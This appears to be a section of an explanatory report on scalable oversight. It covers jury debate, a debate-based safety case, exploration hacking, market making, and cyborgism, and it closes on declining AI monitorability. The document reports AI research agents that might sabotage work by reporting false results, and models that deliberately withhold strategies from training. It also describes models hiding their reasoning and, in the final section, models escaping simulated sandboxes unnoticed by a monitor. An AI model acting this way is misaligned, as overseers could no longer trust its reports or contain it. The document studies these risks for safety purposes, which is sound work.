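### Juries with different blind spots

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says that judges' errors let a dishonest debater win only if the errors are systematic and the debaters can steer the argument towards them. As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes debate by jury, in which several people judge each debate.

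A jury helps if its members have different blind spots. Suppose each juror misjudges a recognisable 10% of steps, and the jurors' errors are unrelated. A majority of three misjudges only 2.8% of steps, so the chance that a 20-step argument contains a misjudged step falls from 88% with one juror to 43% with three. With nine jurors the chance is about 2%, because a dishonest debater would have to find a step that at least five of them misjudge.

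A jury can be wrong more often than a single juror if the jurors share a bias. When 60% of people hold the same false intuition about a step, one randomly chosen juror will be wrong 60% of the time, and the majority of nine randomly chosen jurors will be wrong 73% of the time. Majority votes improved on individual verdicts in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, but participants in that experiment were right more often than not after the debate.

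AI juries show how little voting can add when errors overlap. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61%. The strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. A developer could try to pick jurors who err on different questions, but could only measure where each one errs on questions with known answers, and would have to hope that the pattern carries over to other questions.

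### A safety case based on debate

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* to find out what debate would have to achieve. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

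The argument makes four claims:

1. Debate training has brought the model close to a global equilibrium of the game, where neither debater could gain much by any change of strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share small.
4. In this setting, that many errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

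#### Guarantees about exploration

Rewards can shape only the behaviour that a model tries. If both debaters avoid a strong counterargument, the judge never hears it and training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call it exploration hacking when a model avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Scores would level off and training would look complete, even though the game was far from its equilibrium.

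The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One suggestion is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is evidence she wasn't exploration hacking. Others involve studying the network's internal workings. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee. Brown, Kirch and colleagues set out to build debaters that persistently hold back on some topics but not on others, so that such methods could be tested on them.

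#### Good human input

Even perfect exploration would only teach the model to satisfy its judge. Buhl and colleagues imagine an enormous debate that follows every argument and counterargument, with a human judgement at the end of each branch. That debate would be too large to run, so the real debate has to reach nearly the same answers by following one branch. The safety case must also establish that the enormous debate would give correct answers.

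Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out during training, so their safety argument needs a limit only on systematic errors. Because a model would stand in for people most of the time, the argument also needs a limit on how far the model's judgements depart from theirs. Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide evidence, but people may have other biases on questions where nobody can check the answer. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts, and they avoid some of the difficulty by excluding questions of value. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list contested values as a separate obstacle to human supervision, alongside biased judgement, limited attention, limited expertise and the difficulty of reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

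Another idea is to let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be wrong. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses how a protocol might do something like this, and describes the result as partial mitigation. Blocking would need limits, because a dishonest debater would have an incentive to block any claim that exposed it.

#### A setting that tolerates errors

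Debate training can't guarantee that the model will never be wrong, so the argument applies only where a few mistakes do little damage. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each remaining error and ask how many the agent would need for serious sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, an average of 10 are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is below one in a million. But the average would also be 10 if every third run had 30 bad actions and the others had none. The argument therefore needs evidence that errors don't cluster, as well as a low average.

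Predictable errors also weaken the final check, in which a version of the model debates the finished paper several times and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, only one false paper in 100,000 will pass five debates. But if the judges always miss the same 10% of false papers, those papers will pass all five.

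The safety case fails where a single action could be catastrophic, because errors would do their damage before further training could correct them, and a model might behave well until it had the chance to take such an action. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the argument to these settings, but conclude that with current techniques it isn't strong even where no single action could be catastrophic.

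### What the evidence supports so far

Theoretical work has made the most progress on the claim that equilibrium play is mostly correct. Prover-estimator debate was unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote, but it now has a corrected proof, and Li and colleagues have added a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Both protocols avoid obfuscated arguments by giving up on fragile ones. Neither makes human judgements accurate, and the experiments suggest that this is the weaker half of the claim. Recchia and colleagues add that some earlier successes of simple oversight methods were probably due partly to human evaluators knowing facts that the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

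The claim about training has less support. The experiments described earlier show that debate can improve a model's answers, but a rising score doesn't show that the debaters are close to an equilibrium, and several of the judges became less reliable during training. The experiments also ended when training did, so they don't test whether further training would keep errors rare during use.

*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) is a small project on the danger that the safety case was written for. It tested whether debate helps an AI judge tell sabotaged research projects from honest ones, a task that people do poorly, and found little or no benefit over a judge working alone. Sending many agents to look for specific kinds of sabotage raised the score by about 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the gain could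 be due to chance. The work is at an early stage and tests debate as a way to detect sabotage, not as a way to train an honest researcher. Still, it is evidence against assuming that debates would make the final check on a paper reliable.

### What market making and cyborgism would need

A safety case for market making could keep the same outline. Developers would have to show that the market maker accurately predicts people's final beliefs and that both models are myopic. They would also need an exploration guarantee for the trader, because the coin example suggests that even a myopic trader may gain by withholding facts.

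Market making would need more reliable human input than debate. In the theoretical form of debate, people have to be right about only one small step, whereas in plain market making they have to reach the right conclusion after reading a whole exchange, so the order and style of the arguments can more easily mislead them. Letting the trader quote predictions would make each judgement smaller, but an error in one prediction could then spread to others. To keep the model accurate during use, people would have to continue reading full exchanges for a sample of new questions.

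Cyborgism has no training game, so a safety argument for it cannot rest on claims about equilibrium. It would instead need evidence that the base model has no aims of its own and that the person really steers, as well as a measured rate at which people let false passages through. Researchers could estimate this rate by planting errors among the branches and counting how many survive, separately for each kind of error and for people with different expertise. Nothing in the method lowers that rate over time, and longer texts give errors more chances to get in. The argument would be easiest to make when the output is a list of ideas that someone else will test.

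### Models that are harder to monitor

These arguments also depend on people being able to see what a model is doing, which is becoming harder. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report that drew on 25 expert interviews, AISI warned that the means of overseeing AI were likely to erode. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) followed up in December with tests of new models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Many of the properties that oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the work.

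凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. The report also says that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

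AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. A monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

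Debate depends less than ordinary monitoring on reading a model's private reasoning, because an opponent has a reason to expose flaws in what the model says openly. The safety case is more vulnerable to hidden reasoning. A debater that silently decides not to use an argument leaves no record of the decision, which makes exploration hacking harder to detect. The sandbox results are also a reason to demand strong evidence that the agent can't leave its datacentre. Market making would need tools that detect planning inside the network, since written reasoning might not reveal it. AISI's figures don't concern base models, but the same difficulty could arise in Loom, because comparing branches will reveal less of a model's reasoning if the model can do more of it without writing it down.
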